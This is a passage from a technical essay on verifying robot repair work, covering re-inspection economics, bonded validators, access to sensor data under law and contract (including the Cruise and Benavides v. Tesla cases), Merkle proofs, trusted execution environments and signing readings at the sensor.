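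Robotics researcher Chris Paxton writes in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (2026) that some teams that volunteered to evaluate programs often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. *HATCH* reports that the maintainers withdrew the affected results and marked entries based on few runs.

Blinding guards against biased judgements but not missing ones. An evaluator who abandons a comparison after seeing how it is going could bias the ranking without recording a false result, though neither account establishes that this happened. Audits were missing in the Gujarat scheme too. Roughly 30 percent of the plants filed none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that in the old system these included the especially dirty plants. A client should therefore keep a list of the inspections that are due and mark any that never took place as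 "not shown", as it would a missing reading. A missed inspection is easy to overlook on a building site, where the next trade may cover the work within a day.

Central testing closes that gap but has drawbacks. Paxton calls RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark in which NVIDIA's staff run every entry, "in many ways the gold standard", because nobody can submit their own run. But when he wrote, it had few entrants and NVIDIA's newest model was at the top. Nothing suggests that the ranking was wrong, but a rival has little more than NVIDIA's word to rely on. Testing on real hardware costs far more. Paxton once ran a household-robot competition at Meta that drew roughly 60 teams, of which the organisers briefly tested three in a real apartment.

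*HATCH*, by Shiza Charania of Midas Robotics, proposes a compromise between central testing and taking entrants' word for their results. Robots would work through a kind of escape room in which sensors score each task. For example, a seating sensor confirms that a peg is flush with its hole, and a pressure plate confirms that a game piece has reached its final square. Each sensor also releases what the robot needs for the next task, so the robot can't skip one. Entrants would build the room from public plans, run it themselves and submit the video and sensor logs. Occasional organised events, which are trustworthy but expensive, would check whether the home results are reliable.

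This division of labour also makes sense for paid work, where the operator could supply cheap evidence on every job and an outsider could carry out expensive checks on a few. But the entrant also builds the room and wires up the sensors, so it could rig a seating sensor to always report "flush". *HATCH* is a two-page workshop proposal with no results, and it does not say who would audit the submissions.

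### How many jobs to re-inspect

Suppose skipping the final test run saves the operator $80 a job, and the operator reports a test anyway. The client re-inspects a random share of jobs, $p$. A re-inspection exposes a false report with probability $d$, and an exposed operator loses $L$ in refunds, penalties and future work. If $g$ is the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

$$p \times d \times L > g$$

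With $g$ = $80, $L$ = $1,000 and $d$ = 0.9, the share must exceed 80/900, or 8.9 percent. If a visit costs $150, re-inspecting 9 percent of jobs adds $13.50 to the average cost of a job. The required share is sensitive to $g$, $L$ and $d$.

| Situation | Share to re-inspect |
|---|---|
| As above | 8.9% |
| The re-inspector spots only half of the false reports | 16% |
| Cheating saves $300 | 33% |
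| The operator loses only a $200 refund | 44% |

The last row shows a common but bad arrangement. If an operator's only penalty is refunding the jobs where it gets caught, occasional checks do little to deter it. Raising the penalty is usually cheaper than inspecting more, until the penalty exceeds what the operator can pay or a court will enforce.

Re-inspectors also make mistakes, and a heavy penalty then falls on honest operators. If a re-inspection wrongly condemns good work with probability $a$, honesty costs the operator $p \times a \times L$ on average, and the condition becomes

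$$p \times (d - a) \times L > g$$

With $a$ = 0.05, the share rises to 9.4 percent. The honest operator expects to lose nearly $5 a job and will add that to its prices. So a disputed finding should get a second measurement before anyone imposes the penalty.

The operator has to be unable to predict which jobs will be checked, or when. Gujarat's plants knew the audit date in advance and could have run their filters harder that day, but the back-checks were unannounced. For a repair, the client should draw the job for checking only after the operator has filed its completion report, and the operator shouldn't control the random number used in the draw.

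Re-inspection also measures how common false reports are, and this takes more checks than people tend to expect. If 5 percent of reports are false, the probability that 60 random checks include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

This assumes that a re-inspector recognises every false report. With $d$ = 0.9, it takes 66 checks to reach the same probability, and if only 1 percent of the reports are false, even a perfect re-inspector needs 299. At a re-inspection rate of 9 percent, the client reaches 60 checks after about 670 jobs, and even if all 60 are clean, they are compatible with a false-report rate of almost 5 percent. A plant that orders 50 repairs a year can deter cheating by re-inspecting 9 percent of them, but it will learn very little about the operator's honesty from its own checks, so it would gain by pooling results with the operator's other customers.

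A penalty deters only a party that weighs gains against losses. The operator can do this, but the robot may not. A fine won't change a control program that reports "sealed" whenever its gripper has finished turning, unless the operator retrains, repairs or replaces it. The penalty still gives the operator a reason to check its own robots, but the client shouldn't count on it to deter false reports that the operator doesn't know about.

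Robots that share a software version are likely to share its faults, so false reports may be absent from most of a fleet and frequent in one part of it. The client should therefore re-inspect some jobs from each version and restart the count after an update. If one robot files a false report, the client has reason to re-inspect other jobs done with the same version, more than one technician's dishonesty would justify re-inspecting colleagues' work.

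### Bonded validators

Some blockchain projects propose making the checkers risk money too. Konnex, a company developing a network for robot work, describes one such scheme in *Proof-of-Physical-Work (PoPW), TEE, and contracts*. The record of a job would combine the signed instruction, the robot's sequence of actions, its sensor data, and scores from validators who have no stake in the operator. Validators and the "miners" who compete to do the work would each post a financial bond. The network would take some or all of that bond (called slashing) for "proven misbehavior" such as fraud, collusion or bypassing the device's attestation.

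Konnex is a vendor describing its own design, and it gives no data on how often validators catch fraud. The contracts that would hold payment in escrow between robots are still on the roadmap, and the first public test network may not include them. Konnex acknowledges that independent scoring fails if someone can spoof the sensors, and it relies on protected hardware to sign readings as the device takes them.

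The bond is supposed to make an attack cost more than it could bring in. In the re-inspection formula, the bond replaces $L$, but $d$ has to become the probability that somebody can *prove* the fraud to whoever controls the bond. If somebody has tied a plastic bag over the gas detector, the validators score the job as a success and nothing in the record shows wrongdoing, so nobody forfeits the bond.

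Suppose a check can prove one such fraud in twenty, so $d$ is 0.05. With a gain of $80 and a bond of $1,000, the required share of jobs checked is 160 percent, so even checking every job would not be enough. For checks on 10 percent of jobs to be enough, the bond would have to exceed $16,000. Few small inspection firms could post that much, and those that could would charge for tying up the money and for the risk of losing it by mistake.

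One bond may also cover many jobs. If a validator has 50 jobs open and can gain $80 by falsely passing each one, it could gain $4,000 while risking a $1,000 bond. The bond should therefore grow with the value of the open jobs. A bond in the network's own token also loses half its deterrent effect if the token loses half its price. Konnex plans to add a bond in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, which would reduce this problem.

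It is less clear who would decide that fraud has occurred. Konnex says disputes lead to slashing and refunds "according to the contract and validator layer". If that means validators reread the same files, they will have no more evidence than they had the first time. Accuracy pay in Gujarat also put the checkers' money at stake, and it relied on colleges that went back to the factory and measured again. A bonded validator likewise needs an outsider to visit the pump and check its work. With that check in place, a bond is useful mainly when the validator or the operator is small, anonymous or abroad, because the money is already set aside when the re-inspector finds a leak.

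## Securing access to the sensor data

An inspector who reaches the pump ten days after the repair has to rely on recordings from the day of the repair, as does a validator who never visits. The operator, the robot's manufacturer or the site owner usually holds those recordings, and can withhold them or release only the parts that suit it. The client should therefore agree on access to them before the robot starts work.

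### Who holds the data and who needs it

The manufacturer's cloud service often holds a third store of data, in addition to the operator's job record and the site owner's fixed instruments. It tends to collect diagnostic logs and software histories, and the manufacturer may own the only program that can decode them.

| Relying party | What it needs | Who usually holds it | When | For how long | Calibration and software records |
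|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Raw readings and video behind each acceptance condition, plus the operator's summary | Operator; site owner for fixed instruments | Before payment | Until the warranty and the time limit for legal claims have run out | A certificate for each instrument; the robot's software version on the day |
| Payer | The verifier's result, with a reference to the data behind it | Verifier | Before payment | As long as it keeps its payment records | Confirmation that the verifier checked them |
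| Insurer | Raw data from the job and from the period around a loss | Operator; manufacturer's cloud | After payment, once somebody claims | The policy period plus the time limit for claims | The same, plus every update since the job |
| Regulator | Raw data from an incident, plus the operator's written account | Operator; manufacturer's cloud | Within days of the incident | As the law prescribes | Safety software versions and a log of changes |

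Apart from the regulator's, these periods are practical suggestions.

The client will want both the raw data, which are the readings as the sensor produced them, and the processed data that software derives from them. An hour of raw gas readings is tedious to go through, but a processed result such as "no leak found" may not show that the software discarded the three highest readings as noise.

### Cruise and the last twenty feet

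On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It did so because its detection system had not registered anyone under it, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. A record built only from the car's detections might have missed the dragging, but the video showed it.

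The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in a video call and left out the dragging. They tried to show the video, but the part showing the dragging didn't play because of technical difficulties. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, Cruise supplied a recording that included the post-crash footage later that day, before it filed its first written report. The report form asked for post-crash details, but neither that report nor the follow-up on 11 October mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise first reported this on 3 November.

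California's regulators got less footage than NHTSA. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) describes a phone call on 3 October in which Cruise's representative told an analyst only that the car had stopped at once and contacted remote assistance. In a declaration also filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst said the representative neither showed nor offered any video. Commission staff requested the video on 5 October and received it on 19 October. Nine days after the crash, NHTSA had the post-crash footage, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a shorter recording and was trying to get a longer one, and the Commission had no video.

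On 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its driverless permit, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission called this misleading in a ruling that set out allegations, which Cruise later settled. Cruise had proposed to pay $75,000, and the Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had not given a full account. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to the higher figure. Cruise also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had submitted a false report.

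NHTSA's experience shows that somebody has to compare the raw data with the written account, because holding the data isn't enough. Cruise controlled what the Commission received and when. A client can avoid this by having the same recording go to every relying party at the same time. NHTSA also made Cruise report material software updates every 90 days, and a client with a long maintenance contract could reasonably require the same. But a client can't suspend an operator's permit, so it needs the data before it pays.

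### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) covers the dispute over the car's data.

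After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its recordings into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla produced camera video and diagnostic logs but maintained it had never received the complete snapshot. It said it had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip and found nothing.

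In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla conceded that it had held the data since the beginning of the case.

The plaintiffs alleged a deliberate cover-up, including an attempt to delete the file. They asked the court either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the car as defective. Judge Beth Bloom refused both in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent but had not wilfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot. Tesla's lawyer said in an interview that the company had been "clumsy" with the data, according to The Spokesman-Review.

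In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and the driver 67 percent. Marquette Law School (2025) puts the damages at more than $42 million compensatory and $200 million punitive. It is hard to tell how much the missing file influenced the jury. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about the file. It also objected that the judge had ruled the data handling irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla's consciousness of guilt. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November it urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

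For a client, the finding of negligence is in some ways more worrying than a cover-up would have been, because it means that even an honest operator may fail to hand over the data. The plaintiffs got the snapshot five and a half years after the crash, and only because a second copy had survived in police custody. The court awarded money for the search but did not assume that the missing data favoured the plaintiffs.

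### What the EU Data Act gives a user

The European Union's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, meaning roughly any item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit them, which includes most repair robots. The party that controls the data, called the data holder, must give the product's user the readily available data free of charge, at the same quality as the holder's own and with the metadata needed to interpret them. Where relevant and technically feasible, the user gets the data continuously and in real time. The user can also tell the holder to send the data to a third party, which may have to pay for them.

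Manufacturers must also design products placed on the EU market after 12 September 2026 so that the data are accessible by default, and directly accessible to the user where that is relevant and feasible. The date applies to each unit, not each model, so a robot of an old model is covered if its manufacturer first supplies that unit in October 2026. The user of an older unit still has to ask the data holder for the data.

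The Act covers raw and pre-processed data but excludes conclusions that somebody has invested substantially in deriving from them. It therefore covers a robot's joint torques but probably not its conclusion that the seal is seated. This suits verification, since the client needs the readings more than the robot's conclusions. A more serious gap is that the Act sets no minimum retention period, although the seller must tell the buyer how long the data are meant to be kept. It also largely exempts data from products made by micro and small enterprises, which include many robot makers.

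The right of access still applies to data that contains trade secrets. The holder must identify the secrets and can insist on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement, before it discloses anything. If the two sides can't agree on safeguards, or the user ignores them, the holder may withhold the secret parts. It may refuse a request outright only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. In either case, it must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority.

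The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would amend the rules to let a data holder refuse access if there is a high risk that trade secrets would reach parties in countries with weaker legal protection. A client outside the EU, or with a verifier outside it, should check whether this change has become law before relying on the existing rules.

### Whether the client is a "user"

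Under the Data Act, a user is someone who owns the connected product, has a contractual right to use it temporarily, or receives a "related service". A client who orders a pump repair probably doesn't qualify, because the operator owns or leases the robot and directs it, while the client receives a repaired pump. The repair doesn't count as a related service because the term covers digital services, such as software the product needs to perform one of its functions.

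A client that rents the robot and directs it with its own staff is a user. Subscriptions are harder to classify. If the robot is kept at the client's plant and the client schedules its rounds through an app, the client could argue that it has a temporary right to use the robot, or that the app is a related service. The operator would answer that it still supervises and maintains the robot and sells only inspections. Until a court decides such a case, a client would be unwise to rely on this argument.

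It may have better luck with its own equipment. If the client owns the pump and a connected pressure transmitter, it is the user of both and can demand their data from whoever holds them. (Verifying a repair may also take diagnostic access to the pump's controller.)

The definition also leaves out people a machine injures. If the Key Largo crash had happened in the EU under the Data Act, the victims would have had no right under the Act to request the car's data, but the owner could have asked Tesla for the readily available data and had Tesla send them to the victims' lawyers.

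A client who isn't a user can still get the data through the operator, who normally is the robot's user. The contract can require the operator to instruct the manufacturer to send the data to the client as a third party. A third party may use the data only for purposes agreed with the user and must delete them when it no longer needs them for those purposes. The agreed purposes should therefore cover later disputes and warranty claims as well as acceptance. Otherwise, the client may have to delete its evidence once it has paid.

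### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires some records that the Data Act doesn't. Machinery must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration. Its control system must keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy must keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year.

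A verifier could use these logs to check, for instance, whether somebody changed the robot's safety software the day before the job. But the Regulation requires the five-year log and the one-year record only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives clients no right to see them, though a client can ask in the contract for a copy of the software log, which the machine has to keep anyway. The logs are also about safety, so a robot can record every emergency stop and keep no data on whether the seal leaked.

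### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Data Act. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a vehicle's owner or lessee the rights to data in its event data recorder, which records the seconds around a crash. Right-to-repair laws in several states give owners and repairers access to certain diagnostic information. None of these laws gives a client who hires a repair robot a general right to the robot's recordings.

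Regulators can demand data in their own fields, as NHTSA did from Cruise under its standing order on crash reports. Anyone else can sue and then use discovery, the procedure by which each side must produce relevant evidence. This can be slow, as the Benavides case shows, and for a $1,000 repair it would cost far more than the repair.

Courts punish the destruction of evidence. Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions in Trade Secret* describes a dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide, in which AllRide destroyed its internal emails. The court called the amount of destroyed evidence "staggering" and ordered a default and financial sanctions against AllRide. But under the federal rules, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost it intended to deprive the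 other side of it. An operator whose server overwrites the pump video after 30 days would probably escape that presumption, unless the contract provides otherwise.

### Contract terms that fill the gaps

The following terms would cover most of what the law leaves open for the pump job.

- The robot copies its recordings, during the job or within an hour of finishing, to storage that the client or a neutral custodian controls. The operator can add files but can't change or delete them, and the client's read access survives a payment dispute, the end of the contract and the operator's insolvency.
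- The completion report includes a manifest, which lists every recording the robot made, with its start and end times, size and digest.
- The raw data remain available until the warranty and the time limit for claims have expired. Once either side gives notice of a dispute, neither may delete anything.
- The files come in a documented format, such as MCAP, an open format for robot logs, together with units, the source of the timestamps, calibration certificates and software versions. Before the first job, the operator supplies a trial export and the client confirms that its own software can open it.
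- A missing or unreadable recording counts as "not shown" for every acceptance condition that depends on it. The operator pays for a new measurement, and if nobody can repeat the measurement, the condition fails.
- The operator gets the manufacturer's agreement to these terms, including a way to decode the files, before it accepts the job.

The manifest would have helped in the Benavides case, where the plaintiffs spent more than a year asking for a file that Tesla believed it didn't have. Had they held a list showing the snapshot's size and transmission time, Tesla could hardly have concluded that the car never sent it. The trial export addresses another of their complaints, that Tesla had produced some data in an unsearchable and unusable format. (The judge made no specific finding on that.)

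The term on missing recordings is the one an operator is most likely to resist, and its deduction must be large enough. If a failed seal test costs the operator $800 in rework but a lost recording costs only a $100 deduction, the operator saves $700 each time the recording of a failed test disappears. When nobody can repeat the measurement, a missing recording should therefore cost the operator at least as much as a recording of a failed test. An exception is fair when the client caused the loss, for instance through a network failure at the plant, but somebody still has to measure the seal again before anyone can call it good.

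Storage needn't be expensive. If the operator records one compressed frame of 200 kilobytes each second, a 17-minute job produces about 204 megabytes, and 50 such jobs a year produce about 10 gigabytes. Several cameras recording at 30 frames a second would produce far more, so the parties might keep full-rate video only for the steps that the acceptance conditions cover.

Under the EU Data Act, an unfair term on data access doesn't bind a business if another business unilaterally imposed it. The Act lists as unfair a term that gives the party imposing it the exclusive right to decide whether the data it supplied conform to the contract. An operator therefore can't bind a client by unilaterally imposing such a term, but the protection doesn't cover terms the two actually negotiated.

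### Proving that one frame belongs to the recording

An operator may have good reasons not to hand over a whole video, since it may show a technician's face, the client's neighbours or the manufacturer's unreleased gripper. Under EU law, anyone who passes on footage of identifiable people also needs a legal basis for doing so. Selective disclosure lets the operator reveal part of a record and prove that the part belongs to the original.

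A Merkle tree does this with ordinary hashes. Suppose the video of the repair has 1,024 frames. The operator's software hashes each frame into a 32-byte digest, then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 digests. It repeats the pairing until, after ten rounds in total, one digest remains, called the Merkle root. If anybody changes a single frame, the root changes too. At the end of the job, the operator signs the 32-byte root and sends it to the client with the signature.

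Later the client asks for frame 700, which should show the seal just after the restart. The operator sends the frame and ten digests, one for each round, namely the neighbour that the software joined with the frame's branch in that round. The client hashes the frame and rebuilds the branch:

$$h_0 = H(\text{frame}), \qquad h_{k+1} = H(h_k \,\|\, s_k) \ \text{ or } \ H(s_k \,\|\, h_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 9$$

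Here $H$ is the hash function, $s_k$ is the neighbouring digest in round $k$, and $\|$ joins two strings. The frame's number determines which digest goes on the left, so the operator can't present frame 12 as frame 700. If $h_{10}$ equals the signed root, the frame belongs to the recording. The ten digests take up 10 × 32 = 320 bytes, compared with 32,768 bytes for a list of all 1,024. A video twice as long would need one more digest. Practical designs also hash frames and pairs of digests slightly differently, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a frame.

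Blurring a face changes the frame's digest, so a blurred frame no longer matches the root. The operator can prepare for this by dividing each frame into 16 tiles and hashing the tiles separately. That makes 16,384 tiles and 14 rounds, so the proof for one tile is 448 bytes. The operator can then reveal the tiles around the seal and withhold the one with the technician's face.

Hashing alone doesn't hide a reading that has few possible values. If a withheld pressure reading can take only 1,000 values, anyone who has its digest can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches. Appending a secret random number to each reading before hashing prevents this, provided the operator reveals that number only with the reading.

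The proof doesn't show that the 1,024 frames are the whole recording, because the operator could have dropped some before building the tree. Frame numbers and timestamps from the camera make gaps easier to spot. The proof also doesn't stop the operator from showing only favorable frames, so the client should choose which frames to see after receiving the root. If a leak is visible in 20 of the 1,024 frames and the client picks 50 at random, it has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of them. The client would do better to ask for every frame after the restart, when a leak is most likely to show.

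Checking the work against a recording depends on the operator handing over the frames. Nobody can tell from the video's root, a 32-byte digest, whether a pump is dry, because the video cannot be recovered from it. The same goes for a sealed bundle of evidence that a receipt identifies only by its digest. If the operator deletes the video, the root still binds the operator to a recording that no longer exists. The client therefore needs both the root and a right to open the data, and the operator's refusal to give access should count as a missing recording.

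### Checking data that the client never sees

If the operator won't reveal even selected readings, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For the pump, the statement could be that all 600 pressure readings under a particular Merkle root were between 4.8 and 5.2 bar. The operator's software computes the proof from the readings, and the client's software checks it against the root. If the statement is false, the operator has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

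With Merkle proofs, the client checks a sample of the data, whereas this method lets the client check a calculation over all of it. It is practical for thresholds and totals, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so a large model that judges video would require a great deal of it. The proof also covers only a statement written in advance. A steady fall in pressure from 5.2 to 4.8 bar would satisfy the statement, though an engineer who saw the curve would want to know the cause. The proof would still be valid if somebody fed invented readings into the tree, so it should also cover the sensor's signature on each reading.

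A TEE, the isolated processor area that can prove which code it runs, handles video more easily. The client and operator agree on a checking program, which runs inside the TEE on the full recording. Only the result leaves the TEE, along with signed evidence of which program produced it and perhaps a cropped image of the seal. The manufacturer's gripper stays secret, and the client knows that nobody substituted a more lenient program. But both sides have to trust the processor's maker and the physical security of the machine, so a neutral party should host it instead of the operator.

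Running the program in a TEE also doesn't make it more accurate. A vision model that often mistakes a half-seated part for a seated one will still do so, and the client can't check the video to catch the error. The operator should therefore still deposit the encrypted raw recording with a custodian. If the parties disagree about the result, an expert they both accept can open the recording under a duty of confidentiality and examine the seal frame by frame.

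## Protecting a reading from the sensor to the record

A Merkle root protects a recording from the moment the operator's software computes the root. By then each reading has passed through a sensor chip, wiring and several programs. If somebody changed a reading on the way, the root protects the changed version. The client therefore needs to know where on this path the protection starts.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of AI systems that act in the physical world. It divides a robot into four layers: the sensors and motors, the drivers and message-passing software, the algorithms that make decisions, and the cloud services. Its central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. A reading from the gas detector near the pump's shaft passes through most of these layers, and different people can interfere with it in each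 one.

| Where the reading is | Who could change it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The air around the detector | Anyone who can reach it | A test with a known gas; a second detector elsewhere |
| The sensor chip and its settings | Anyone who can send it commands | Locked settings, recorded with each reading |
| The wires to the processor | Anyone who can open the housing | Authentication on the wires; a seal on the housing |
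| The driver, the program that operates the sensor | Whoever can update the robot's software | A signature made before the driver gets the reading |
| The robot's other software | The operator, its suppliers or an intruder | The same signature |
| The network | Someone with access to the plant's network | Encryption and signing in transit |
| Storage | The operator's or cloud company's administrators | A digest or root that the client already holds |

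The chip's settings are easy to forget. If somebody switches the detector to a range ten times wider and the software still assumes the old one, the record will show a leak of 50 parts per million as 5. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites research in which injected commands changed the operating modes or sampling rates of a drone's sensors.

### What protection in transit leaves open

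Robots can encrypt and sign the messages that their programs exchange, and a secure web connection does much the same for an upload to the cloud. Somebody on the plant's network then can't see the leak reading or alter it unnoticed. But the software signs whatever number it receives, so a false number also gets a valid signature. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real robot arm that telemetry falsified before signing passed as authentic. A longer key wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to break the cryptography.

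Cameras have the same weakness at an earlier step, in the link between the image sensor and the processor. In most phones and cameras, this link carries the picture unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025). Someone with access to the hardware can feed in a fabricated video, and an authentication app on the device will sign it as if the device's camera had recorded it. The MIPI Alliance, the industry body that maintains the standard for this link, published security specifications for it in 2024, mainly for use in cars. They let the processor check that a picture came unaltered from a genuine sensor, but they don't provide evidence that an outside party could check.

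### Signing at the moment of measurement

The remedy is to sign the reading before the robot's ordinary software receives it. This requires a TEE or a secure element (a small tamper-resistant chip made to hold keys) next to the sensor. With a secure element in the gas detector, the process would be as follows.

1. The secure element generates a key pair. The manufacturer signs the public key together with the detector's serial number.
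2. A laboratory calibrates the detector. An authorised technician stores the calibration certificate's identifier in the secure element and locks the detector's settings.
3. At the start of the job, the client's software sends a random number, which the secure element will include in every record.
4. The detector takes a reading and passes it to the secure element over dedicated wires.
5. The secure element adds the time, the calibration identifier and the next value of a counter that can only go up. It then signs the whole record.
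6. The robot's software forwards the record. It can delay or lose the record, but any alteration invalidates the signature.
7. The client's software checks the signature, the random number and the calibration certificate, and looks for missing or repeated counter values.

The dedicated wires matter because a secure element that takes its input from the robot's main processor would sign an invented reading just as it would a real one, and the signatures would look the same.

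The counter reveals a gap in the middle of a recording. If the records run from 4,001 to 4,600 and 4,212 is missing, that record was lost or removed. But an operator could cut off the end of the recording undetected, for example by forwarding nothing after 4,550, just before the seal starts to leak. The client should therefore fix the number of readings in advance or require a signed closing record.

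A timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produces it. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or more than ten minutes a year. Someone has to correct it, and that person should not be the operator.

The choice between a secure element and a TEE depends mostly on how much data the sensor produces. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes secure elements as among the simplest and supposedly most secure options, but limited in features and performance. They are fast enough for a gas detector that takes one reading a second, but a video camera needs a faster processor. A TEE can also cost less. The smart-meter design in *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) keeps each meter's key in a TEE on the main chip to avoid buying a separate secure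 element. The paper claims comparable protection for the key, but it describes only software attacks, not physical ones.

Ordinary firmware is the worst place to store a signing key. Jang recounts that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras more than a decade ago, which compromised both makers' image authentication systems.

Few acceptance conditions use raw readings, so some program has to convert or average them without breaking the link to the sensor. *Cerisier* (2026), a method for proving that protected programs behave as intended, includes an example. One protected program has exclusive access to a sensor, and a separate one processes its readings after checking where they came from. A verifier who checks the processing program can then be sure that the values really are processed sensor readings. (The example is a proof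 about software, in which a memory location stands in for the sensor.)

### Earlier work on trusted sensors

The idea comes from research on phones. In *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, Saroiu and Wolman (2010) observed that phone users could easily fabricate sensor readings and sometimes had a reason to, such as faking a location. They proposed two designs based on a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that holds keys and can be used to verify which software a machine has started. The cheaper design needs no new hardware beyond the TPM and reads the sensors from an isolated software environment. The more secure design, which they also describe in a patent application from the same year, builds signing into the sensors themselves. Builders of repair robots face the same trade-off, and existing robots can usually adopt only the cheaper design.

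Liu, Hojjati and colleagues (2018), in *AliDrone*, applied the idea to an operator with a motive to lie. Their system lets a drone operator prove that its drone stayed out of no-fly zones. A TEE on the drone reads the GPS receiver and signs each position with a key that the operator can't obtain. Because a drone has a maximum speed, two signed positions limit where it can have been in between. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from some point to the two positions, the drone can have visited that point only if

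$$d_1 + d_2 \le v_{\max}(t_2 - t_1)$$

The points a drone could have reached between two signed positions, given its top speed, form an ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the no-fly zone, the drone can't have entered the zone. The same reasoning applies to a repair robot on the ground. If it can move at 2 metres per second and signs the same position twice, 10 seconds apart, it can't have been more than 10 metres away between the two readings.

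The alibi also reduces computation, because the drone needs frequent signatures only near a zone. In a test near an airport, using a car instead of a drone, 14 signed positions were enough to replace 649. The system ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, and signing five positions a second took about 5.6 percent of its processing capacity. The extra power consumption was roughly 10 milliwatts, according to a model. These figures are for 1,024-bit keys, which are too short for current US federal signature rules. With 2,048-bit keys, the computer couldn't keep up with five positions a second. The researchers suggested holding the positions in protected memory and signing the whole flight at once, which would also suit a repair job.

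AliDrone assumes that the GPS receiver and its signals are genuine. The researchers acknowledge that a dishonest operator could connect a device that outputs false positions, which the TEE would sign. They recommend that manufacturers embed the GPS chip to prevent this.

A signature can't show that a reading is correct, so *New Directions* (Wu, Quintão Pereira and colleagues, 2017) proposes "proof-carrying sensing", which looks for physical traces in the data. For example, the frequency of mains electricity constantly drifts slightly around 50 or 60 hertz, and the drift is nearly identical across a grid. Audio and video recordings can pick up this drift, so an examiner can date a recording by comparing its hum with a log of the grid's frequency.

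Their paper sets out a research direction and doesn't test a finished system. This approach relies on physical traces being hard to fake from a distance, but a repair robot's operator has equipment on site and could record the hum and add it to an old video. The method is better suited to catching careless substitution than determined forgery.

### What recent implementations cost

Noori and Shepherd built protected acquisition into a small processor with an accelerometer, which measures motion and vibration. Once trusted start-up software has configured the sensor, a one-way switch gives a fixed circuit sole access to it until the next reset. The circuit encrypts each sample and adds a tag that reveals any change. Ordinary software carries the result to the processor core, where a special instruction decrypts it and releases the sample only if the tag is valid and its sequence number is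 new.

Protection adds negligible delay. A protected sample takes 51.9 microseconds, including 49.0 to read the sensor and only 0.3 for the two cryptographic operations. The protected system handled 5.3 percent more samples per second than a conventional one, probably because the fixed circuit replaced slow software steps.

Power use is a bigger drawback. The estimate for the whole system rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The extra 250 milliwatts hardly matters for a robot driving motors, but over a day it adds up to 6 watt-hours, about what a pair of AA batteries holds. That is too much for a wireless leak detector meant to run for years on a battery. Design software produced these estimates for a reprogrammable chip, and a purpose-built chip would probably use much less.

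An outsider can't verify the design's samples, because the same secret key protects and checks them and never leaves the device. Something else would have to sign a sample for the client, after software has already received it. The design also relies on the sensor and its wiring being trustworthy. Its sequence numbers show the order of the samples but not their age, and they count requests rather than physical measurements. The protected path can handle about 19,000 requests a second, but the sensor was set to produce 100 measurements a second, so at full speed around 190 consecutive samples could repeat the same measurement.

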